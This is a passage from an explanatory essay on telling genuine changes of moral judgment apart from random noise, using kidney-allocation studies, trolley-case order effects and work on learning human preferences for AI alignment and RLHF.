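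Three signs would suggest a real change of mind, and a slip would normally show none of them. The new answer should last. Ana should also change her answers in similar cases, such as other pairs whose gains differ by three to five years. And she should be able to give a reason, such as what she saw on the ward.

Each sign can mislead, though. People may repeat an answer only because they remember it, and if Haidt is right, they often invent their reasons afterwards. A change can also be real without being an improvement. If Ana came to favour patients who reminded her of her brother, her new answers might last and spread to other cases, but she would have become biased.

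### Do new answers last?

Finding out whether a change lasts takes at least three answers. Suppose someone holds a steady view on a yes-or-no question but sometimes gives the wrong answer by chance. If their first two answers differ, one is their usual answer and the other is a slip, and the slip is equally likely to have come first or second. Their third answer will therefore match their first half the time, however often they slip, whereas someone who has changed their mind for good will never return to their first answer.

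Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected a third round of answers to their sacrificial dilemmas from 241 people. If people had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two sessions, their odds of switching again by the third were about five times as high as those of people who had not (odds ratio 4.94, 95% confidence interval 3.59 to 6.85). The researchers concluded that the changes did not generally persist, which counts against the idea that people had changed their minds for good reasons.

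However, people who switched once can be more likely than others to switch again even if most of them don't. About 14% of answers switched sides between the first two sessions and 12% between the next two. Combined with the odds ratio, these rates imply that about 32% of the people who had switched on a dilemma switched back, while about 9% of the others switched for the first time. These estimates are rough because the odds ratio comes from a model that also allows for differences between people and between dilemmas.

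If the changes were pure noise, slightly under half of people would be expected to switch back, since they could also answer "neither". If 32% is about right, fewer did. If about one third of the changes were lasting and two thirds were noise, roughly that many people would switch back. The share of lasting changes may be smaller, because by the third session some people probably remembered their previous answer and repeated it.

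Lasting changes need not come from reflection, so the researchers also looked for signs of reflection. Participants completed questionnaires about how willing they were to revise their beliefs and how much they enjoyed thinking, and solved puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. Willingness to revise beliefs did not predict who switched sides. People who enjoyed thinking switched slightly more often, while people who did well on the puzzles switched slightly less often.

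These weak results are hard to interpret because reflective people may change their minds more often for good reasons but make fewer slips, and the two tendencies could cancel out.

The researchers also asked participants whether they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas after thinking about it or discussing it outside the study, and about 16% said they had. These people accounted for 19% of the switches between the first two sessions, so they switched only about 1.2 times as often as everyone else. The question did not ask which dilemma they had reconsidered, and people often misremember how they reached a judgment. Even so, if reflection had caused most of the switches, the people who reported it should have accounted for more of them.

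### Changes in the kidney comparisons

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues studied a larger group and collected more answers from each person. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who had completed at least three valid sessions of kidney comparisons, including 132 who completed all five. The sessions were about two days apart on average. Each contained 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, including how much they used to drink and the chance that their body would reject the kidney.

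Six comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, similar to the rates in the smaller kidney studies. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

The researchers again measured response stability (how often people gave their usual answer) and model stability (how often models fitted to different sessions chose the same patient). This time they corrected model stability for chance agreement:

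model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models of Ben agree on 80% of pairs. If each model chooses the left-hand patient in half of the pairs, they would agree on 50% by chance, so his model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups:

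| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | People | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also narrowed to fewer features, but started with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their relative importance |

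A median split puts about half of the participants in the unstable category on each measure, however stable they are. The measure of model stability also adds up one score for each pair of consecutive sessions. If the researchers applied it as written, someone who completed three sessions had two scores instead of four, and could look less stable for that reason alone.

The group of 153 may not have changed their priorities. Random errors would lower both measures, which would help explain why the two were strongly correlated (.65).

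Random errors could also make people seem to use more features than they do. Keswani and colleagues measured how widely people spread weight across features using entropy, which is 0 if one feature determines every choice and 2.08 if all eight matter equally. A model fitted to coin flips would give each feature a small, meaningless weight, so its entropy would probably be high, and the weights would change from session to session. The people in this group also answered faster than the 55 whose models were stable, which suggests that some were careless. The researchers mention random responses as a possible explanation.

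The measure of change in this group's priorities adds each new change to the previous total, so it can never fall. Its strong growth from session to session, with a correlation of .74, is therefore less informative than it seems.

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models look more like people who weigh patients in a settled way but waver when the choice is close. Ben might belong in this group if his priorities varied from day to day but averaged out over 60 comparisons. The 49 people with stable answers but unstable models could have changed their priorities in ways that did not affect their answers to the six repeated comparisons.

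Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is not just random noise, because people contradicted themselves more when the choice was difficult, when they used more features and when they took longer. But noise in weighing the patients would also produce more contradictions in difficult cases. Predicting where people will be inconsistent does not show that they had reasons for changing their answers.

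The timing of the changes is better evidence. If people kept the same rule and only made random errors, models from sessions a week apart should agree as often as models from sessions two days apart. Instead, model stability was slightly lower when more time had passed (correlation −0.12). One sentence in the paper calls this correlation positive, but the reported value and the researchers' conclusion show that it is negative. Some people's priorities therefore seem to have drifted, but elapsed time accounts for only about 1% of the variation in model stability.

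### Tired or settled?

The people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the study went on. Suppose Ben does the same. In his first session, years of life gained account for 40% of the total weight in his fitted model, waiting time for 30%, dependents for 20% and body weight for 10%. By his fifth session, years gained account for 80% and waiting time for the rest. The entropy of his model falls from 1.28 to 0.50.

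Ben may be tired after 240 comparisons and, to save effort, look at the first number he cares about and ignore most of the others. His earlier answers would then be a better guide to what he values. Or comparing so many patients may have convinced him that dependents and body weight shouldn't count, in which case his later answers are the better guide. Psychologists who study how preferences are constructed have found that people sometimes start with complicated ways of choosing and simplify them with experience.

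Ben's choices could be exactly the same under both explanations, so analyzing the choices alone could not show which explanation is correct. His consistency would not settle the question either, because a tired person who looks at only one number may be extremely consistent. If fatigue makes Ben ignore dependents that he still thinks should count, his choices become less noisy but newly biased against parents.

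A third possibility is that Ben's rule never changed and he just made fewer mistakes with practice. Mistakes give irrelevant features some weight in a fitted model. As he made fewer, those weights would shrink, and he would appear to be narrowing his attention.

Participants who completed all five sessions rated how strongly each feature had influenced their choices. These ratings differed most from the fitted models in the two groups with stable answers, because people in those groups rated more features as important than they seemed to use. This is a small clue that some of them still considered the neglected features relevant, as the fatigue explanation would predict. But the difference between the groups was borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words. People may also rate a feature as important just because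 it is on the list.

Sessions took about 22 minutes each and were days apart, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off between them, but boredom with the task might have persisted. Researchers could check by inviting people back after a few months. Someone who had been bored might start using the neglected features again, while someone with a settled view would not. Researchers could also show Ben two of his own conflicting answers and ask which he now endorses and why.

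### Does reflection make answers steadier?

Reflection could move people's answers in one direction, make them less scattered, or do both. Most experiments on reflection measure only the average answer, so they can detect a change in bias but are poorly suited to detecting a change in noise.

In the first of two experiments in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had some people solve puzzles with tempting wrong answers before judging moral dilemmas. These people gave more utilitarian answers than people who judged the dilemmas first. According to FORRT's entry for the paper in a database of replications, later attempts by Cova and colleagues (2018) and Boyce and colleagues (2023) failed to repeat the result. The failures fit Rehren's meta-analysis, in which encouraging deliberation had hardly any effect on such judgments.

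The second experiment used a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, like that of Julie and Mark. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive only when participants had extra time to think before answering. This is closer to a reasoned change of mind, since the quality of the argument mattered. But the sample was small for four groups. *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, a Czech paper about the experiment, reports 142 participants, or about 36 per group.

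In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making people reflect, in five experiments with about 1,800 participants. They made some people wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, promised others double pay for the right answer, told a third group they would have to explain their answers, and gave a fourth a mathematical puzzle first. The questions were about knowledge and the meaning of names, not morality. In one, participants decided whether Wanda knows what time it is when she reads it from a stopped clock that happens to be right.

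The researchers compared people who were encouraged to reflect with people who were not, and reported a difference in only two of 18 comparisons, one of which could easily have been due to chance. In both, the people encouraged to reflect were less likely to give the answer most philosophers give. People who took longer without being encouraged to, or who said they liked analytical thinking, did not generally give different answers either.

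These results are good evidence that brief reflection does little to change the average answer to such questions, but much weaker evidence about its effect on noise. Suppose 80% of people hold a certain view, but everyone answers by coin flip a fifth of the time. That view will receive 74% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). If reflection eliminated every coin flip, the share would rise only to 80%, and a comparison between two groups of about 40 people would usually miss that difference. If people were evenly divided, the share would not change.

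A direct test would be to ask the same people the same moral questions on several days, encourage them to reflect on some of those days, and compare how often they contradicted themselves. The kidney study has some indirect evidence. Even after allowing for the difficulty of the comparison and the number of features a person used, response stability was about eight percentage points lower at a person's slowest pace than at their fastest. So there is no sign here that extra time made people steadier, though the result doesn't show that thinking longer made them inconsistent, since the researchers could only estimate how difficult each person found a comparison.

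### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the trolley cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though philosophers have often thought about these cases for years.

In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other case from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). In the other case, the only way to save the five people was to push a man in front of a runaway boxcar or to drop him into its path by pulling a lever, depending on the version.

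The average rating of the switch case was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, after a case that most people find worse. Participants were also much more likely to give both cases the same rating if the switch came second:

| Cases | Same rating, switch first | Same rating, switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and switch | 46% | 70% |

Philosophers were about as susceptible as the others, including those who claimed expertise on these cases or said they already had a stable opinion about them. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when the switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so it does not show that specialists are more susceptible, but it also doesn't support the idea that they are less susceptible.

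Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others. This reflection changed their judgments, with only 39% giving the two cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases biased their judgments just as much.

The wording of the outcomes had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster that would kill several hundred people, and chose between saving some of them for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the text described the outcomes as lives saved, and 79% chose it when the text described the same outcomes as deaths. Among other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

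*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects. But one finding from 2012 did not replicate. In that study, order also influenced whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. 62% accepted it in one order and 46% in the other. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction.

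If the order varied from one occasion to the next, this bias would show up as noise. Someone who shifted by the average amount and saw the switch case first half the time would vary by about half a point around their own average from this alone. The experiments do not show how much other noise there is in philosophers' judgments, because each participant rated each case only once. Philosophers might contradict themselves less often than other people from week to week when the order stays the same.

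An order effect might also reflect reasoning. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to save five people may see the switch case as similar and judge it more harshly to be consistent. Spreading a judgment to similar cases was one of the signs of a real change of mind. But if these people had changed their minds about the switch, they should still judge it harshly a month later, even when it comes first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open whether order effects could be rational in some way.

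### Learning from consequences

People sometimes change how they make moral decisions after seeing how earlier ones turned out. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tested this in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, which reports four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. In each of 13 realistic dilemmas, a moral rule favoured one option and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants read the outcome of each choice before moving to the next one.

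The researchers decided the outcomes in advance. For a random half of participants in the first experiment, following the rule always turned out well and weighing costs and benefits always turned out badly. For the rest it was the reverse. The share choosing the cost–benefit option changed accordingly:

| What turned out well | First dilemma | Last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing costs and benefits | 52% | 68% |
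| Following the rule | 56% | 44% |

People might simply have learned that it is better to act than to do nothing. To separate this from learning about ways of deciding, the researchers made the moral rule favour acting in some dilemmas and not acting in others. Their models suggested that many participants had learned which way of deciding to trust. In one model, a person tracks how often each approach succeeds. Someone who starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure for cost–benefit reasoning, and then sees three good outcomes and one bad one from using it, will expect it to succeed about 67% of the time (4/6).

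The learning spread beyond the original task, a pattern that random slips would not produce. It influenced how people donated money and how they answered questions in what they thought was a separate study by different researchers. An earlier report, *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), found that it carried over to a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes.

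It is less clear that people could have given a good reason for the change. In the first experiment, most of those who said they had taken outcomes into account seemed unaware of the pattern behind those outcomes. A change can also spread to new cases without a good reason. In the *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* experiments, people learned arbitrary moral rules from feedback within 30 trials, then applied them where they no longer received feedback.

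This kind of learning can create a bias. Maier and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two sets of outcomes, so which way their judgments moved depended on chance rather than on which approach works better in general. Most participants considered the outcomes plausible, and it was sensible to learn from them. Similarly, a doctor whose first few risky decisions happened to end well could become too willing to take risks.

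It can also create noise. Suppose Ana judges her rule by whether each transplant succeeds, scoring a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and updates her confidence in the rule with the learning formula from Cushman's theory. If she starts at 0.50 and moves halfway towards each new result, her confidence will rise to 0.75 after a success, fall to 0.38 after a failure and rise to 0.69 after another success. If she abandons the rule whenever her confidence falls below 0.50, she will drop it after the failure and return to it after the next success. Moving only a twentieth of the way each time would keep her confidence between 0.49 and 0.53. With the larger steps, she could give the result of the last transplant as her reason for every change, but her changes of mind would rarely last.

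## How can a person's rule be separated from errors in applying it?

Even a model with Ana's exact rule would get her Friday answer wrong. She chose Patient A nine times out of ten, so the best prediction for that pair is always A, which is right 90% of the time. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model can reach on a person's answers, given how often that person contradicts themselves. A model that scores well below the ceiling has missed something about how the person chooses, but one that reaches it may still describe the wrong rule.

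Researchers estimate the ceiling by repeating questions. If someone gives their usual answer to a question with probability p, the ceiling for that question is p. Response stability overestimates p when there are few repeats, so a better starting point is a, the chance that two of the person's answers agree. Since a is 1 − 2p(1 − p), solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 76% therefore implies a ceiling of 86%. The formula works for one question at a time. If questions differ in stability, applying the formula to their average agreement gives too high a ceiling.

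The ceiling for a random set of comparisons also depends on how many are hard, because people contradict themselves more on hard kidney comparisons than on easy ones. A model could exceed the ceiling if it had more information about the occasion. If Ana always slipped on Friday evenings, a model given the day and time could predict her slips, but it would be copying her mistakes.

### A judge whose rule is known

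With a real person, nobody can compare the fitted rule with the true one. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, therefore simulated five judges with known rules, borrowing strategies that people had described in the kidney interviews. The first judge awards up to three points:

- one to the patient who would gain more years of life
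- one to each patient who has any dependents
- one to each patient who has waited more than six years

The judge subtracts B's points from A's, adds random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and chooses A if the result is above zero. The table shows how often the patient with more points wins. Its last column assumes that half of all patients have dependents, half have waited more than six years, and no two patients would gain the same number of years.

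| Lead in points | Leader wins | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 2 | 98% | 25% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 6% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives a noise ceiling of 80%. If a third of the pairs also tied on years gained, the ceiling would be 78%.

The model that Cousins and colleagues propose predicted 76% of this judge's answers, and a model with the exact rule might do only slightly better. The fitted model also had the right shape, because its scores rose between no dependents and one, and again when the wait passed six years. Logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each feature by a weight, reached 74%, and a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 68%, but neither made both cutoffs easy to see.

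### Editing each feature, then combining

The proposed model has two stages. It first edits each feature by turning its value into a score. For someone who cares only whether a patient has dependents, the score is 0 for none and the same positive number for one, two or three. For someone who ignores work hours, every value scores 0. The second stage adds up the differences between the two patients' scores and converts the total into a probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

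P(A over B) = σ( Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)] )

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the patients' values on feature i, hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ is the sigmoid. If σ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula and every editing rule is a straight line, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

Cousins and colleagues derive this formula from four axioms about how a person chooses:

- Swapping the order of the patients makes no difference.
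- The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival against whom that patient would win with that probability.
- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

With the Bradley-Terry curve, for example, the second axiom means that odds multiply. If someone chooses A over B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B over C 80% of the time, they must choose A over C 94% of the time (odds of 16 to 1). A weaker version of the last axiom lets one feature change how the person edits the others.

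A person's actual rule can violate these axioms. Suppose Ana's rule leads her to prefer Paul to Quinn, Quinn to Rosa, and Rosa to Paul. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the model would have to classify at least one of these preferences as an error, even though Ana applies her rule perfectly.

Even the first simulated judge breaks an axiom. If three otherwise identical patients would gain 10, 15 and 20 years, the judge gives the 20-year patient a one-point lead over each of the others, and the 15-year patient a one-point lead over the 10-year patient. But the model requires the lead of 20 over 10 to equal the sum of the other two leads, which is two points. The same problem arises for anyone who counts the features that favour each patient. This may be why the new model beat the main alternatives for every simulated judge except one who chose that way.

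### Similar accuracy, different rules

Cousins and colleagues also fitted their model to real people's answers from Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies, using 15 participants from Study One and 40 from Study Two. They left out the repeated comparisons. They trained each model on 70% of one person's answers and used it to predict the rest.

| Average accuracy | Study One | Study Two | Simulated judges |
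|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With real people, the two-stage model was at most one point better than logistic regression, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the rules it finds. But the two models can produce quite different rules. For one participant in Study One, the two-stage model was 78% accurate and logistic regression 76%. Both showed that dependents and drinking mattered most to this person. Only the two-stage model suggested that any number of dependents counted about the same, and that years gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. This difference could change who gets a kidney, as could the differences between the strategies in the interviews.

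Random comparisons are a weak way to tell which rule a person follows, because most rules agree on most pairs. If someone follows one rule 90% of the time and a rival rule gives the same answer on 96% of pairs, the true rule will predict 90% of the person's answers and the rival 87% (0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1). Cousins and colleagues had only about 100 test answers per person, too few to detect a three-point gap reliably. But on the pairs where the rules disagree, the true rule would be right 90% of the time and the rival 10%. Researchers could fit both rules to a person's answers from one session, then ask about twenty of those pairs in the next.

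### Unstable people are harder to predict

Keswani and colleagues tested how much instability affects prediction in a study of 404 people. They trained neural networks on each person's own answers, and GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. For one type of personal network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher among the 153 people who were unstable on both of the study's measures than among the 147 who were stable on both. For GPT-2, the gap was 5 points. But GPT-2 made more errors than the personal networks in every group, so its smaller gap does not mean that it predicted unstable people better. A model of the average person will mispredict people with unusual views, even if those views are stable.

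Part of the 16-point gap comes from the noise ceiling, which no model can overcome. Someone who departs from their usual answer 15% of the time has a ceiling ten points lower than someone who does so 5% of the time. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because one of the two measures was how well models from different sessions agreed, and people whose models disagree are almost bound to be hard to predict.

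The networks also got worse with time for people who were unstable on both measures. Errors increased with the number of comparisons since training when the network had learned from the first, third or fourth session, though for the second session the increase was not quite statistically significant. Keswani and colleagues connect this to changing preferences. But only one session remained after the fourth, so in that case the errors must have increased within a single sitting of about twenty minutes. Tiredness seems a more likely cause than a change of values.

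### Errors that a model should have predicted

When a simple model mispredicts an answer, either the model is missing part of the rule or the answer was noise. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, offer a way to tell these apart in very large datasets. Let f be the true pattern in people's answers and g the simple model's prediction. If the noise is random, then

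average (answer − g)² = average (f − g)² + noise variance

Suppose the model typically misses the true pattern by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The average squared error is then 109, of which 100 comes from noise. A researcher who looked for missing features by studying the model's largest errors would mostly find answers where the noise happened to be large.

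Their method replaces the raw answers with the predictions of a second, much more flexible model:

1. Train a flexible model, such as a neural network, on the whole dataset.
2. Fit a simple model that people can interpret.
3. Find the cases where the two models disagree, and work out what the simple one is missing.
4. Add that feature and repeat until both models predict about equally well.

The name comes from the idea that a model should "regret" only those errors it could have avoided.

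Agrawal and colleagues tried this on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected roughly 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare. They used the 15 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model gave a value to each of twenty character types, including girls, female doctors and dogs, and added penalties when the car had to swerve and when pedestrians were crossing illegally.

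In the dilemma with the largest raw error, the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, more than 99% of 649 participants let it kill the people. The simple model and the neural network both predicted the opposite, so the researchers suspected that the data were wrong and saw no reason to change the model. Random slips by 649 separate people would hardly all go the same way, so the cause may have been a recording fault.

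Disagreements between the two models were more useful because they suggested that people also respond to differences between the groups as a whole, such as age or sex. Adding principles of this kind closed much of the gap in accuracy between the models. The researchers then confirmed three more specific effects in new experiments, including one they call criminal dehumanization.

The method works only when the flexible model's own errors are smaller than the noise, which takes a lot of data. The network did worse than the simple models on small samples of the Moral Machine decisions. It also did worse on the answers from the kidney participants, who gave only a few hundred each, so the method is not yet much use for studying one person.

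Pooling millions of people's answers brings a different problem. The network was given only the dilemma, not who was answering, so answers from someone who consistently disagreed with the majority would look like noise. The method can also count a bias as part of the rule, because a flexible model can show which answers are predictable, and mistakes can be predictable too. For example, the network could value a girl on the left differently from a girl on the right, so if people favoured one side of the screen, it could learn that preference.

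### Three explanations of the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's values cannot be separated from their mistakes using behaviour alone. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, the person's values and a "planner", which is the process that turns those values into choices, including every bias and slip. Any set of values is compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the values are.

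Three of the possible explanations of Ana's ten answers are especially simple:

| Ana is | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Exactly what she chose each time, including B on that Friday | Always picks what she values most |
| Perfectly contrary | The opposite of what she chose each time | Always picks what she values least |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a routine that happens to produce these answers |

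All three explanations fit Ana's answers perfectly. Under the first she made no mistakes, under the second she made ten, and under the ordinary explanation she has a rule and slipped once. Asking her about more patients would not show which is right, since each explanation can be extended to cover the new answers. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

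Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the strange explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each row of the table needs little more than a description of Ana's behaviour. A realistic account is longer because it has to describe her values and her weaknesses separately. Reversing both her values and her way of choosing adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't rule out the contrary version of any account either. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic account was the shortest, though that language would probably be contrived.

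People may still be able to know what Ana values despite this result. They often agree about when someone has made a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about how values lead to behaviour. A model needs such assumptions too, and it cannot learn them from choices.

The most common assumption is that people usually choose the option they value more, and do so more reliably when the difference in value is large. This rules out the contrary and indifferent versions of Ana and treats her Friday answer as a slip because it is rare. Bradley-Terry models and the two-stage model both rely on this assumption, which fails when people make the same mistake regularly. If Ana had misread the columns every time, fitting either model to her answers would lead us to conclude that she wanted the kidney to go to the patient who would benefit less.

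Researchers can also specify in advance what counts as a bias. Under the axiom that the patients' order makes no difference, any preference for the left-hand patient is an error, even if it never varies.

The other option is to collect evidence besides choices, such as Ana's remark that she must have mixed up the columns. But a remark is also behaviour, and Ana could have said the opposite of what she meant. Researchers therefore have to assume that people are usually sincere and that they know why they chose as they did. The first assumption is easy to accept, but Haidt gives reasons to doubt the second.

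### Preferences about the whole rule

Most models of pairwise comparisons also assume that a person can judge each comparison on its own. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that this assumption can fail badly when people care about the overall pattern of decisions.

In a version of one of their examples, Ben has two kidneys to divide between two hospitals. He thinks each hospital should get one, but he slightly prefers the hospital in his home town. When a researcher asks which hospital should get the first kidney, Ben can't decide by equality, because that depends on where the second kidney goes, so he follows his slight preference. The same happens when the researcher asks about the second kidney. A model fitted to these answers would allocate both kidneys to the hospital in his home town.

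If equality makes up 90% of what Ben cares about and loyalty 10%, splitting the kidneys scores 0.95 (0.9 plus half of 0.1), sending both to his home town scores 0.10, and sending both to the other hospital scores 0. The model has therefore learned nearly the worst possible policy from answers that were all sincere. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this the concern for equality does not affect the comparisons, so even an unlimited number would not reveal it.

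The proof assumes that Ben gives equal consideration to every way the other kidney might be allocated. A real participant might assume that it would go to the other hospital, or might alternate between the hospitals to keep things fair. Alternating would show up as noise in the answers, because the participant would answer the same question differently depending on what they had said before. Flanigan and Si similarly suggest that some apparent inconsistency comes from asking about single cases when people care about the whole rule, but nobody has yet measured how much.

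They also study what happens when people have to choose despite being undecided. They distinguish indifference, where neither side has a strong reason in its favour, from conflict, where both do. In their simulations, simulated people with five priorities settled undecided cases by tossing a coin, following their top priority, or favouring the candidate most like themselves. The method for learning these priorities wrongly assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry noise, and its estimates were off by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. The decisions it recommended lost only 0.5 to 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but the worst single decision lost 17 to 39%. Forced choices may therefore distort a description of someone's rule more than they harm most of the decisions based on it.

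Letting the simulated people say they were undecided made learning much faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, about 25 questions gave more accurate estimates than 100 forced choices. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the advantage might be smaller with real people, who could say "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking.

To check whether people really are undecided, the researchers reexamined the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision in 18. But those signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common whenever people think aloud. McElfresh and colleagues found stronger evidence of indecision, since many people in their study chose to flip a coin when they could.

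### Answers with no preference behind them

Separating a rule from errors makes sense only if there is a rule. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that there often isn't one behind the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

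- **Non-attitudes:** the person has no opinion but answers anyway.
- **Constructed preferences:** the person forms an opinion on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.
- **Measurement artifacts:** the answer comes from a misunderstanding or a badly designed task.
- **Genuine preferences:** the answer reflects something the person actually values.

In one dataset, people rated 683 pairs of nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. For about 20% of the pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these cases, the items were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

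The researchers classified only inconsistent ratings, so these figures do not show how common non-attitudes are in general. They also relied on what the items were about, calling the greeting ratings non-attitudes because a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what people can value, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

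Their most important claim is that averaging people's ratings does not cancel out inconsistency. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. The more consistent half rated the requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If this is right, averaging everyone's ratings makes the requests look less harmful than the more consistent people think they are.

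There are less worrying explanations, however. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings and consistency tend to go together. Random answers also average about 50, which would lower careless people's ratings if most requests deserved more than that. Carelessness would be a good reason to leave people out, but if the pattern comes from the lack of room at the top of the scale, a filter would wrongly remove people with sincerely lenient views. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve models trained on such ratings.

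### Adding words to choices

If people's choices are not enough to identify their rule, researchers can ask them to comment on what a model has inferred from those choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with 450 people who each judged 20 everyday moral dilemmas, and with 449 others who chose between films. The options differed in many ways at once, so a single choice did not reveal which difference mattered. The researchers had a language model write reasons for choosing each option and group those reasons into ten named dimensions, such as privacy and social harmony.

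One group of participants only made choices. The other two also saw three statements after each choice about what it seemed to show they cared about. People in one of these groups could confirm or remove each statement, and people in the other could adjust it on a five-level scale. The table shows how much each step improved predictions of a person's other choices, in percentage points:

| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
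|---|---|---|
| Using named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding confirmed or removed statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding adjusted statements | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Both kinds of comment helped for moral dilemmas. For films, confirming or removing statements made no reliable difference, but people in that group clearly preferred the summaries of their tastes that drew on their comments. So people can prefer a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better than another. This would fit Haidt's view of people's explanations.

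The comments helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, so they may mainly have filled in missing information. The experiment could not show whether the comments also corrected for people's errors, because it scored each model on how well it predicted actual choices, including mistakes. If someone's comments helped a model ignore a consistent bias, the model's score would go down. A better test would be to ask participants afterwards which of their choices they stood by, and score the models on those.

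## Which parts of a person's moral judgment should a model keep?

Whether a model should reproduce Ana's Friday mistake depends on what the model is for, which might be to predict what Ana will say, to describe her moral views, or to find out who ought to get the kidney.

A model meant to predict a person's choices should keep the noise in them. Suppose a hospital expects a thousand decisions like the one in which Ana chose Patient A nine times out of ten. To forecast how many kidneys will go to each kind of patient, the administrators need a model that sends about a hundred of them to B. But this model would misdescribe her morality in those hundred cases, because her rule always favours A. Removing her slips would fix the description, but it wouldn't settle who ought to get the kidney, since the rule itself may be a bad one.

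Much of the disagreement about what a model should keep comes from people having different aims in mind.

### Keep the rule and drop the slips

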